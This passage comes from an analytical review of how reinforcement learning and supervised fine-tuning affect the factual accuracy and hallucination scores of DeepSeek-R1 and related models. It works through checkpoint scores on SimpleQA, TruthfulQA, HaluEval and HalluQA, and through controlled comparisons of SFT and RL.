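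The scores are easy to misread as one continuous path, in which the large round of SFT took Dev2 from 28.2% down to 24.9%. That never happened, because DeepSeek started that round afresh from V3-Base. The sequence contains five real before-and-after steps:

| Step | Training | SimpleQA change (points) | Chinese SimpleQA change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | RL | +10.2 | Unknown |
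| V3-Base to Dev1 | Small SFT | −2.3 | Unknown |
| Dev1 to Dev2 | RL | +10.4 | +5.4 |
| V3-Base to Dev3 | Large SFT | +4.8 | Unknown |
| Dev3 to R1 | RL | +5.2 | −3.2 |

Each of the three rounds of RL raised accuracy on SimpleQA by at least five standard errors. SFT lowered it once and raised it once. These results show that models scored lower right after SFT than after the RL that followed, but they don't support a general claim that SFT damages factual accuracy.

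The measured effects of the two SFT steps also depend on the V3-Base score, which is the least certain number in the table. DeepSeek doesn't state how it prompted the base model on SimpleQA. The V3-Base scores listed beside this one match those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, where most tests included solved examples in the prompt, so the SimpleQA prompt may have included them too. DeepSeek probably gave the reasoning models only the question, since that is the prompt it printed for this test. With a different prompt, the base model might well have scored a few points higher or lower, enough to turn Dev1's loss into a gain and perhaps to remove Dev3's gain. The changes from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1 don't have this problem, because each is between two chat-trained reasoning models that DeepSeek presumably tested in the same way.

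### Facts that the model kept but did not produce

Dev1 has the lowest score of all. DeepSeek said it added the cold start mainly for product reasons, because users preferred reasoning that read like a person thinking in the first person. The cold-start examples were therefore meant to teach a style of writing. DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with RL on mathematics, code, science and logic problems. The resulting model, Dev2, answered about 450 more SimpleQA questions correctly, which helps to explain Dev1's low score.

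RL on those problems is very unlikely to have taught the model facts such as who won an obscure award in 2010, so nearly all of the 450 answers must already have been in Dev1's weights in some form. The cold start therefore made the model less likely to produce those answers rather than erasing them, and RL reversed that effect.

Dev1 answered far fewer factual questions correctly than R1-Zero but was better at programming, which doesn't fit a general decline in ability. On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a test built from coding contests, accuracy rose at every stage, from 17.1% for R1-Zero to 23.2% for Dev1, 30.4% and 33.2% for the next two stages, and 34.4% for R1.

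The learning rate is another possible explanation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev1 and Dev3 at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the peak it had used for V3. A higher rate makes larger changes to the weights, which can disturb more of what a model learned in pretraining. But the rate can't be the whole explanation, because Dev3 was trained at the same rate on many more examples and scored 7.1 points higher than Dev1.

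These scores are also evidence against the idea that a long chain of thought is enough to improve recall. Yao and colleagues suggested that R1 improves because it can write out what it knows before answering. But Dev1 and Dev3 had also learned to write long chains of thought, and neither beat V3, which writes none by default. Dev1 scored lower, and Dev3 scored the same, 24.9%. If the chain of thought helps, it seems to do so only after RL has changed how the model uses it.

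### DeepSeek-V3 as a counterpart

V3 is an odd choice of non-reasoning model to compare with R1, because some of its training came from R1.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to generate V3's training examples for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. To get the accuracy of R1's answers without their length, it trained specialist models on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers, then used these models to write the final examples. V3 is therefore in part a distilled reasoning model that answers briefly. Since DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, the gap between the two models' scores measures something narrower than the effect of reasoning training. A model with no such training could have scored above or below V3.

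DeepSeek used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write V3's training answers for simple question answering, and had people check them. V2.5 got 10.2% of SimpleQA right, about half the score of V3-Base. If V2.5 declined some questions and those refusals stayed in the data, SFT would have taught V3-Base to decline questions that it could answer. This is a guess, because DeepSeek doesn't report how many refusals the data contained. It would explain why Dev3 and V3, which share some of this data, ended up with the same score and why RL then raised Dev3's score.

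The evidence that R1 is more accurate than V3-Base is also weaker than the ten-point gap on SimpleQA suggests. On TriviaQA, V3-Base scored 82.9% in DeepSeek's own test, which used five examples in the prompt and exact matching. Yao and colleagues measured 79.0% for R1 under a more lenient judge. The set-ups differ too much to conclude that R1 is less accurate than V3-Base on TriviaQA. But DeepSeek published no TriviaQA scores for the reasoning checkpoints, and nobody has shown that its reasoning training improved accuracy on that benchmark.

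### Better recall or more guessing

DeepSeek published only the share of correct answers for each checkpoint, so the gains could come from better recall or from fewer refusals.

It is possible to work out how often a checkpoint would need to have declined for guessing to explain everything. Suppose that the later model attempts every question, and that it does as well on the newly attempted questions as the earlier model did on the rest. This is generous to the guessing explanation, because models usually decline the questions they find hardest. If the earlier model's accuracy is $a_1$ and the later model's is $a_2$, the earlier one must have declined at least

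$$d = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

of the questions.

Suppose the model was equally accurate on the questions it attempted before and after each round of RL, and declined none afterward. To explain the rise from 24.9% to 30.1% in the last round, it would have had to decline 17% of questions beforehand. For the first round, from Dev1's 17.8% to Dev2's 28.2%, the figure is 37%. Both rates are plausible, given how often some chat models declined in Wei and colleagues' tests. The whole pattern on SimpleQA could then come from SFT teaching the model to decline and RL reversing this. The RL reward on checkable problems makes this plausible, since declining earns no more than a wrong answer.

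Guessing is a weaker explanation for R1-Zero's ten-point gain. It would require V3-Base to have left 34% of the questions unanswered, and a base model given solved examples normally answers every question. If DeepSeek gave V3-Base no examples, its output may have drifted off topic often enough to reach that figure. Otherwise, much of the gain probably comes from better recall.

The published scores fit either a rise or a fall in fabrication from Dev3 to R1, depending on how many questions each model declined. If Dev3 declined 20% of the questions and R1 declined none, Dev3 would have answered 55.1% wrongly and R1 69.9%, an increase of nearly 15 points even though accuracy rose by 5.2 points. If neither model declined any, wrong answers would have fallen by 5.2 points.

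### R1-Zero as a test of RL without SFT

R1-Zero and R1 are a better comparison of the RL-only and full pipelines than any pair in Yao and colleagues' study, because they share a base model, size and developer, and DeepSeek tested them on the same questions. They tie on SimpleQA, and R1-Zero leads by 2.7 points on Chinese SimpleQA. They tie again on FRAMES, which supplies the relevant Wikipedia articles and asks questions that draw on several of them. R1-Zero scored 82.3% and R1 82.5%, compared with 73.3% for V3.

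R1-Zero trails R1 on some multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. It scored 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, where R1 scored 84.0%, and 85.6% on MMLU-Redux, where R1 scored 92.9%. Some of this gap may come from R1-Zero failing to follow the required format. DeepSeek's prompt for MMLU-Redux requires a small block of structured data, from which a program extracts the chosen letter, and R1-Zero is poor at following instructions. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, while V3-Base scored 58.6%. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test with a simpler format, R1-Zero beat R1 by a point. SimpleQA is probably the fairer test of what R1-Zero knows, because it is graded by a language model that can recognise a right answer in almost any form.

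R1-Zero's SimpleQA result conflicts with the losses that Yao and colleagues found in RL-only models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Several differences could explain the conflict.

Whether RL without SFT helps seems to depend on model size. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters (the last being R1-Zero's size) did improve. The two smaller models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Yao and colleagues saw the same kind of repetition in DeepMath-Zero, and it could lower factual accuracy too.

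However, this can't be a simple size threshold. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with about 10,000 RL updates, and it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version. DAPO-Qwen-32B is as large as the smallest model that DeepSeek found adequate, but it still lost accuracy on both factual tests.

The amount of knowledge a model has stored may matter more than its size. A model trained on more text should have more partly learned facts that RL can help it recall. V3-Base got 20.1% of SimpleQA right, while the base models behind the three smaller RL-only models got between 4.9% and 9.7% in Yao and colleagues' tests. Reasoning ability helps little when the facts are missing. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat V3 on AIME by 63.6% to 39.2% in DeepSeek's comparison but got only 7.0% of SimpleQA right. A shortage of knowledge would explain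 why the smaller models failed to gain on SimpleQA, but it explains much less well why they lost accuracy on TriviaQA, where their base models had answered about half the questions or more correctly.

Answer format could explain some of those losses. DeepSeek's SimpleQA prompt fits R1-Zero's training template well, whereas the solved examples in Yao and colleagues' prompts probably differed from the format the smaller models were trained on. R1-Zero's final answers also didn't summarize its reasoning, so they were unlikely to include a statement that contradicted a correct answer. Rerunning the smaller models with their own training templates and no examples would take little compute and show how much of the loss is due to format.

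R1-Zero's training problems also differed from MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's in that they included science questions and a logic set with some questions that required outside knowledge. Those questions might have helped the model retain its ability to recall facts.

Longer RL training doesn't appear to harm factual accuracy at this scale. R1-Zero finished ten points above its base after 10,400 steps, which should have been enough for a steady loss of factual knowledge to show. DeepSeek reported factual scores only for the finished model, so R1-Zero may have scored higher earlier in training and then fallen back.

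Nobody has tested these explanations separately, though DeepSeek trained a model that could help distinguish them. It applied RL alone to Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model as DAPO-Qwen-32B, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. DeepSeek reported the model's scores on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, but not on SimpleQA or TriviaQA. A loss like DAPO's would have suggested that the base model or its size was responsible, while a gain like R1-Zero's would have suggested that DeepSeek's training recipe was. R1-Zero is only one model, but it shows that RL without SFT doesn't always reduce factual accuracy.

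### Refusals on Chinese SimpleQA

The last round of RL lowered accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA from 66.9% for Dev3 to 63.7% for R1, while accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 5.2 points. R1 also scored below V3's 68.0% on Chinese SimpleQA.

The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper attributed R1's poor result mainly to a tendency to refuse certain queries after safety RL, and claimed that R1 could have exceeded 70% without that training. The revised version leaves out this explanation. Only the last round of RL included safety training. DeepSeek used 12,000 prompts to train for harmlessness, and scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, for harmful content.

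If the claim is right, refusals lowered R1's accuracy by at least 6.3 points, but they could also have reduced fabrication. Suppose that R1 without safety training would have answered 70% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly. If safety training then made it refuse 9% of the questions, replacing right and wrong answers in proportion, it would score 63.7% correct, 27.3% wrong and 9% refused. Accuracy would match the published score, but false answers would fall by 2.7 points, so lower accuracy need not mean more fabrication.

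A model trained for harmlessness refuses questions because of their subject, so these refusals don't show that it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Most of the answers it withheld here would have been correct. DeepSeek doesn't identify the refused queries, but sensitive subjects may come up more often in the Chinese questions, which would explain why accuracy fell on only one of the two tests.

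The explanation is uncertain because DeepSeek published no score for a version of R1 without safety training. The closest available version is Dev3, which scored 66.9% before that round of RL. For the claim to hold, the round would have had to add more than 3 points without the safety training. A gain of that size is plausible, though unmeasured, since the round added 5.2 points on SimpleQA.

DeepSeek's own safety tests also fit poorly with the explanation that safety training made R1 generally more reluctant to answer than V3. DeepSeek put 1,120 questions on risky subjects to both models, half in Chinese and half in English. R1 refused 5.6% of them and V3 refused 8.1%. Trivia questions differ from requests for help with a crime, though, and R1 may refuse more of them than V3 does.

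R1's refusal rate on the same safety questions rose to 27.3% with the external filter that DeepSeek adds to its online service. A test of R1's factual accuracy run through a filtered service could therefore include refusals that came from the filter rather than the model.

The gap between R1 and V3 on Chinese SimpleQA may be smaller than it looks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3 a score of 64.8%, which is 3.2 points lower than in the later report and only 1.1 points above R1's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also differs between the two reports, by 4.1 points. DeepSeek doesn't explain the changes, though it raised the limit on answer length between the two reports. The 3.2-point fall from Dev3 to R1 is no larger than the difference between V3's two scores, so it is weaker evidence than the changes on SimpleQA, where V3 scored 24.9% in both reports.

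## Results on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA

SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall an answer. TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA test whether it can avoid a false one, either by asking questions that invite a false answer or by presenting a false answer beside the true one. Li and Ng (2025) ran these three tests on twelve models in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, published at NeurIPS later that year as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, and found that the reasoning models did worse on all three. R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on every test, although Yao and colleagues had found it more accurate on SimpleQA. R1's lower scores seem to reflect a real difference, but the smaller models' far lower scores are harder to believe and are probably due in good part to how Li and Ng collected and scored the answers.

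### What the tests ask

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns popular errors, and the largest models tested were generally the least truthful.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Li and Ng used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge the answers. Lin and colleagues had built a similar judge that agreed with human graders on 90% to 96% of answers from models outside its training data. Those models dated from 2021 and answered in about a sentence, so it is unknown how reliable such a judge is on the output of a 2025 reasoning model.

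HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. Li and Ng scored it in the same way as TruthfulQA, but with GPT-4 as the judge.

To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires models to combine several facts. They had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question and then pick the more plausible one. One question is which party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". In the original test, a model receives one answer and classifies it as false or not. Li and Ng instead gave models both answers and asked which was correct.

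A wrong choice in this version of HaluEval means that the model failed to recognise a falsehood, not that it fabricated one, because the model makes no claim of its own. Some of the answers written to be false may also be true, because one of the four methods ChatGPT used to write them was to make the answer too general or too specific for the question.

### The scores

Li and Ng compared R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four distilled models with instruct models of the same size and family. Every counterpart was an instruct model, which avoids the mixture of base and instruct counterparts in Yao and colleagues' study. Li and Ng attribute the increase in fabrication to RL, but the four distilled models were trained without RL, and the other two reasoning models were not trained with RL alone.

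The table gives the share of answers scored as truthful (TruthfulQA and HalluQA) or correct (HaluEval). Li and Ng show the counterparts of QwQ-32B and the 14B distilled model only in a chart, not in their own table. The 32B distilled model and the two OpenAI models were not among the six pairs.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | HalluQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
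| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.2 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

R1's losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between R1 and V3 is about 3 standard errors on TruthfulQA, 28 on HaluEval and 2.4 on HalluQA, the smallest test.

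OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. The reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, though only its gain on HaluEval is too large to attribute to chance. Both models are closed, and o1 may not have been trained from GPT-4o, but the result counts against any claim that reasoning training always makes these scores worse.

QwQ-32B and the 32B distilled model differ little on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, given how few questions those tests have. On HaluEval, the distilled model leads by 3.9 points. QwQ-32B probably had RL and the distilled model had none, so these results don't reproduce the divide between pipelines that Yao and colleagues reported. QwQ-32B also scores below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three tests. It would be surprising if a model with over four times as many parameters, probably from the same family, were really that much worse at telling truth from falsehood.

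### Refusals and the conflict with SimpleQA

Declining a question lowers accuracy on SimpleQA but counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, so a model that becomes more willing to answer will tend to score higher on SimpleQA and lower on TruthfulQA. R1 can therefore show this pattern without any change in what it knows.

Suppose that V3 declined a share $d$ of the TruthfulQA questions, that R1 declined none, and that the two were equally truthful whenever they answered. Then

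$$0.530 = d + 0.452\,(1 - d)$$

and $d$ is about 14%. The same reasoning gives 17% for R1's gain over V3 on SimpleQA. The two rates needn't match, since the questions are so different, but it is striking that a modest drop in refusals would be enough to explain both results. Li and Ng, like DeepSeek, published no refusal counts that could confirm it.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with matched instruct models on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and robustness. They did not test truthfulness, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Li and Ng's scores. But they also asked about news from late 2025, after every model's training data ended. The instruct models refused 24.5% of these questions and the distilled models 8.2%. If distilled models are similarly reluctant to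 decline TruthfulQA questions, they will lose points.

Refusals can't explain R1's 18.8-point loss on HaluEval, the largest of the three losses, because a model gains nothing on that benchmark by declining to choose.

### How R1 went wrong on 200 questions

To find out, Li and Ng drew 200 questions at random from those in HaluEval that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. They read R1's responses and sorted the errors into four kinds:

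- **Reasoning error.** A wrong step in the chain of thought led to the wrong answer. This was the most common kind, and Li and Ng attribute most of the errors to it.
- **Inconsistency.** The reasoning was correct but the final answer was not. This was the second most common.
- **Overthinking.** R1 reached reasoning that supported the right answer, carried on, and ended with the wrong one.
- **Other.** This includes incomplete output and answers that did not match the reference.

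These results make it unlikely that R1 scored lower than V3 mainly because of unusable output. If R1's usable answers were right as often as V3's (70.6%), about 27% of its responses would have to be unusable to bring its score down to 51.8%. Those responses would account for over half of the questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. The "other" group can't be that large, because two other groups are larger.

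The sample is less useful for showing that reasoning training caused the errors. Li and Ng's prompt for instruct models also required them to write out their reasoning before answering, so V3 could make the same kinds of mistake as R1. If the two models' errors were unrelated, V3 would have got about 1,500 questions wrong that R1 got right. Li and Ng did not classify any of those errors, which might have the same four causes in similar proportions.

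A "reasoning error" on a factual question can also be a missing fact. If R1 hasn't learned who opened the Royal Spa Centre, it may name the wrong man and then correctly work out his political party. Li and Ng suspect that such errors come from rewarding only the final answer in RL, but a gap in the model's knowledge would explain this kind of wrong step equally well.

### Scores below chance

Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval as Li and Ng ran it, but QwQ-32B and the distilled models in the table score between 11.6% and 33.5%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so chance can't explain scores this low. Either many responses were unusable and counted as wrong, or the models systematically preferred the planted answer.

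If a share $v$ of the responses is usable and a share $a$ of the usable responses is correct, the score is $s = va$. A model that does at least as well as guessing has $a \geq 0.5$, so $v$ is at most $2s$. The table shows what each explanation would require by itself.

| Model | HaluEval score (%) | Most responses that could be usable, if those are no worse than guesses (%) | Planted answer chosen, if every response is usable (%) |
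|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6 | 23.2 | 88.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.6 | 29.2 | 85.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 75.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 | 73.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 |

A pure preference for planted answers is unlikely to explain the smallest models' results. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose the false answer 88.4% of the time, and a pure preference would require it to distinguish true from false answers extremely well. Reversing all its choices would give a score of 88.4%, far above V3's 70.6%.

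A preference for longer answers could produce some of this effect, even if the model didn't know which answers were true. The instructions given to ChatGPT allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the true one, so a model with this preference would often choose wrongly. This could plausibly lower a score to about 40%, but the preference would have to be remarkably consistent to lower it to 11.6%.

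The low scores are also hard to reconcile with how well the same models recall facts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 47.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without being given options. HotpotQA's questions are harder, but a model with that much general knowledge should get more than 14.6% right when it only has to pick the correct one of two options.

HaluEval produced scores like this before reasoning models existed. In the original 2023 tests, Alpaca, an early instruct model with 7 billion parameters, scored 6.7% on the same questions. Each answer shown to it was randomly true or false, so replying "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Unusable replies are a likelier cause of such low scores than the one Li and colleagues suggested, which was that the false answers closely resembled the true ones. Close resemblance would push a model towards guessing,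 which can't take its score far below 50%.

TruthfulQA and HalluQA have open-ended answers, so there is no chance level to compare with, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results are just as odd. The judges accepted about 56 of its 817 answers on TruthfulQA and 14 of its 450 on HalluQA. By Lin and colleagues' definition, a response that breaks off without answering contains no false claim and should count as truthful. Unusable responses could therefore lower the score only if Li and Ng, or the judge, counted them as untruthful. The judge may also have sometimes received the chain of thought along with the answer. A chain of thought often includes wrong ideas that the model later rejects, so a judge reading all of it would find a falsehood in many responses. Li and Ng don't describe what they passed to the judge.

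### Answer tags, matching and temperature

Li and Ng do not report how many unusable responses any model gave. They list incomplete output among R1's error types, which shows that R1 gave some such responses and that Li and Ng counted at least some of them as errors.

Li and Ng's prompts made it fairly easy for a correct answer to be marked wrong because of its format or wording. A model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and only its final answer inside another. On HaluEval, it also had to write out its chosen answer, whereas most two-option tests ask for a letter. In the example above, an exact-match program would reject "the Conservative Party" when the reference is "Conservative". Li and Ng used a full-match rule for their training rewards, but they don't say which rule they applied on HaluEval.

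The prompt seems to affect ordinary models' scores too. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.0% on HaluEval as a base model and 38.4% as an instruct model, but the two versions received different prompts. Instruction training seems unlikely to have made the model that much worse at choosing between two answers.

*Rank4Gen* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also points to a problem with exact matching. It tested four models on SimpleQA questions with retrieved documents, which greatly reduce the need to recall facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B exactly matched the reference answer 13.6% of the time, compared with 59% to 61% for the other three models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters. The distilled model's score rose to 35.6% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, so its responses often contained part of the right answer. The other three still scored 74% to 76% on that measure, so exact matching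 explains only some of the gap. The distilled model may also be worse at using the documents.

The best evidence against a formatting explanation is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score of 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in Li and Ng's table. If they used their own mathematics prompt, which requires the same tags, the model can use the tags reliably on at least one kind of question. Its difficulty on HaluEval would then have to come from copying out the chosen answer, or from something else specific to that test.

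Its 55.5% on AIME 2024 is not useful evidence either way, because Li and Ng probably did not measure it. AIME has 30 problems, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of about 3.3 points, as are the scores for the models they trained. Neither 55.5% nor V3's 39.2% is such a multiple, and 39.2% is exactly the figure DeepSeek published.

Li and Ng ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, a more consistent choice than Yao and colleagues' settings, which differed within pairs. The same temperature may still affect the models differently. A reasoning model writes far more text before it answers, so it has more chances to draw an improbable word that leads to an error. In an invented example where each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the response wrong, a 50-token reply would go wrong 0.5% of the time and a 3,000-token chain of thought about 26% of the time. Real models can correct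 some of these errors, which would reduce the difference.

Random sampling can raise fabrication in ordinary models as well. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a result from HaluEval 2.0, a later, separate test, in which the hallucination rate rose from 26% to 34% when the testers switched from always choosing the most likely token to sampling among the most likely ones. Lin and colleagues and the original HaluEval team used a temperature of zero. Li and Ng's scores are therefore not comparable with the published results on TruthfulQA or the original HaluEval, and rerunning their twelve models at a lower temperature might well shrink the gaps.

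### The distilled 7B model and its mathematical base

Li and Ng compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, their lowest-scoring model on all three tests, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They don't mention that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the gap may therefore come from the mathematics training, which could also have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.5B pair has the same problem. A fair test would run Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself on the three benchmarks.

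The mathematical base is unlikely to be the whole explanation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from a general-purpose model and scores only 1.5 to 3 points higher. The 14B and 32B distilled models, which also started from general-purpose models, score between 18.2% and 33.5%. Size seems to matter more than the mathematics training, whether because larger models know more or because they are better at answering in the format the prompt requires.

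## Supervised training and reinforcement learning from the same base model

Released models differ in many ways, so several groups have each trained two copies of one starting model on the same questions, one with SFT and the other with RL. In each experiment, RL did less overall damage to the model's other abilities than SFT did, and sometimes improved them. It is less clear how much of the damage from SFT was a loss of facts, because the biggest drops came on tests that a model can fail by answering in the wrong form.

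### Qwen3-14B-Base trained two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they had Qwen3-32B write solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions written with Qwen3-32B's reasoning switched on and another on solutions written with it switched off. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and no penalty for drifting from the base model. The RL run lasted 140 steps, or about one and a half passes through the problems, and the SFT runs were equally long.

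| Test (scores in %) | Base | SFT on reasoning text | SFT on ordinary answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
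| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on reasoning text and RL improved the model's mathematics by similar amounts but had opposite effects on the last four tests, which Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning" tasks. The average score on those tests fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after SFT on reasoning text and rose to 53.2% after RL.

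### Lost knowledge or lost answer format

All four models, including the RL model, score below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on HaluEval. As with Li and Ng's low HaluEval scores, unusable answers are a likelier cause than lack of knowledge. The scores almost certainly don't reflect a collapse in the ability to tell true from false.

The best evidence comes from Huan and colleagues' results for the released Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. It scored 70.7% on HaluEval with reasoning switched off and 5.5% with it on. The weights are identical in both modes, so the model can't have lost the knowledge it needed. It must have either failed to reach an answer or given it in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

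One of their examples shows how this can happen. The prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model did so. The SFT model began by planning its response, repeatedly went over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens, and never wrote the email.

CoQA scores are also poor evidence of lost facts, because the benchmark supplies the passage that contains the answer. The base model still scored only 10.0%, which suggests a problem with the form of its replies. The rise to 28.2% after RL may therefore mean that the model learned to reply more usefully.

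The MC-TACO scores suggest that the style of the training text matters more than the use of SFT. SFT on ordinary answers to the same problems lowered the score by 1.6 points, while SFT on reasoning text lowered it by 29.5. On HeadQA, which comes closest to testing stored knowledge, the model lost only 2.8 points after SFT on reasoning text and gained 2.6 after RL.

### Multiple-choice tests of knowledge

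Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the experiment with two smaller models and the same 47,000 problems. Their general-knowledge tests are multiple-choice. The software they used normally scores such questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a rambling answer can't lower the model's score.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen3-4B-Base | After SFT | After RL | Qwen2.5-7B | After SFT | After RL |
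|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

RL beat SFT in all ten comparisons, though SciQ and CommonsenseQA account for most of the difference. Most of the accuracy lost after SFT was also on those two tests. Across OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and HeadQA, Qwen3-4B averaged about 30.5% both before and after SFT, while Qwen2.5-7B's average fell by about 3 points.

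Even these two results may not show a change in knowledge. CommonsenseQA has five options, so Qwen3-4B-Base's 20.1% is about what guessing would give. The model surely had some common sense before RL, and it's unlikely to have learned the rest from mathematics problems. RL probably made it better at matching what it knew to the options. SFT may have made Qwen2.5-7B worse at this, as its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1%.

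*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema et al., 2025) found a smaller difference in knowledge. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics questions, using either GRPO or SFT on R1's reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 62% to 59% after GRPO and to 57% after one pass of SFT. Instruction following fell much further, from 77% to 60% after GRPO and to 34% after SFT. These results support the idea that reasoning training, especially SFT, harms how a model answers more than what it knows.

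Multiple-choice tests could, however, miss a loss that matters for fabrication. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that after SFT on medical exam questions, models still recognised facts about as well as before but were worse at recalling and stating them in open-ended answers. Such a model would keep its MMLU score but give more wrong answers on SimpleQA.

### The survey of released models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released models and calculated a "transferability index" for each. They divided the change in score on each test by the starting model's score, then averaged these relative changes within each group of tests. The index is the non-reasoning average divided by the mathematics average, multiplied by 100. A negative index means that the model got worse at non-reasoning tasks as it got better at mathematics.

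All nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to −166.3 for S1.1-7B. Most RL models had a positive index; the exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8.

The starting models differed too, which weakens the comparison. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, while all the RL models started from base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.6% on HaluEval and the base version scored 17.2%, so an instruct model's score can fall much further. The survey also includes a fairer pair, both called General-Reasoner, which were trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on 232,000 questions covering a wider range of subjects. The SFT version scored 10.8% on HaluEval and the RL version scored 55.7%. On HeadQA, the base model scored 37.6%, the SFT version 39.9% and the RL version 44.0%. Wider training data may therefore be enough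 to prevent the small loss on HeadQA, even with SFT.

The index can be misleading. In the controlled experiment, the model trained with SFT on ordinary answers scored −250.2 and the one trained with SFT on reasoning text scored −41.2, although the first model kept more of its non-reasoning ability. That model's index is worse because it gained less in mathematics, which makes the denominator smaller. Nearly 90% of the RL model's positive result comes from CoQA, where an 18-point gain on a base score of 10.0% counts as a 182% improvement.

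### Measuring how far a model has moved

Huan and colleagues used three measures of how much training had changed a model. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same possible outputs. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it is

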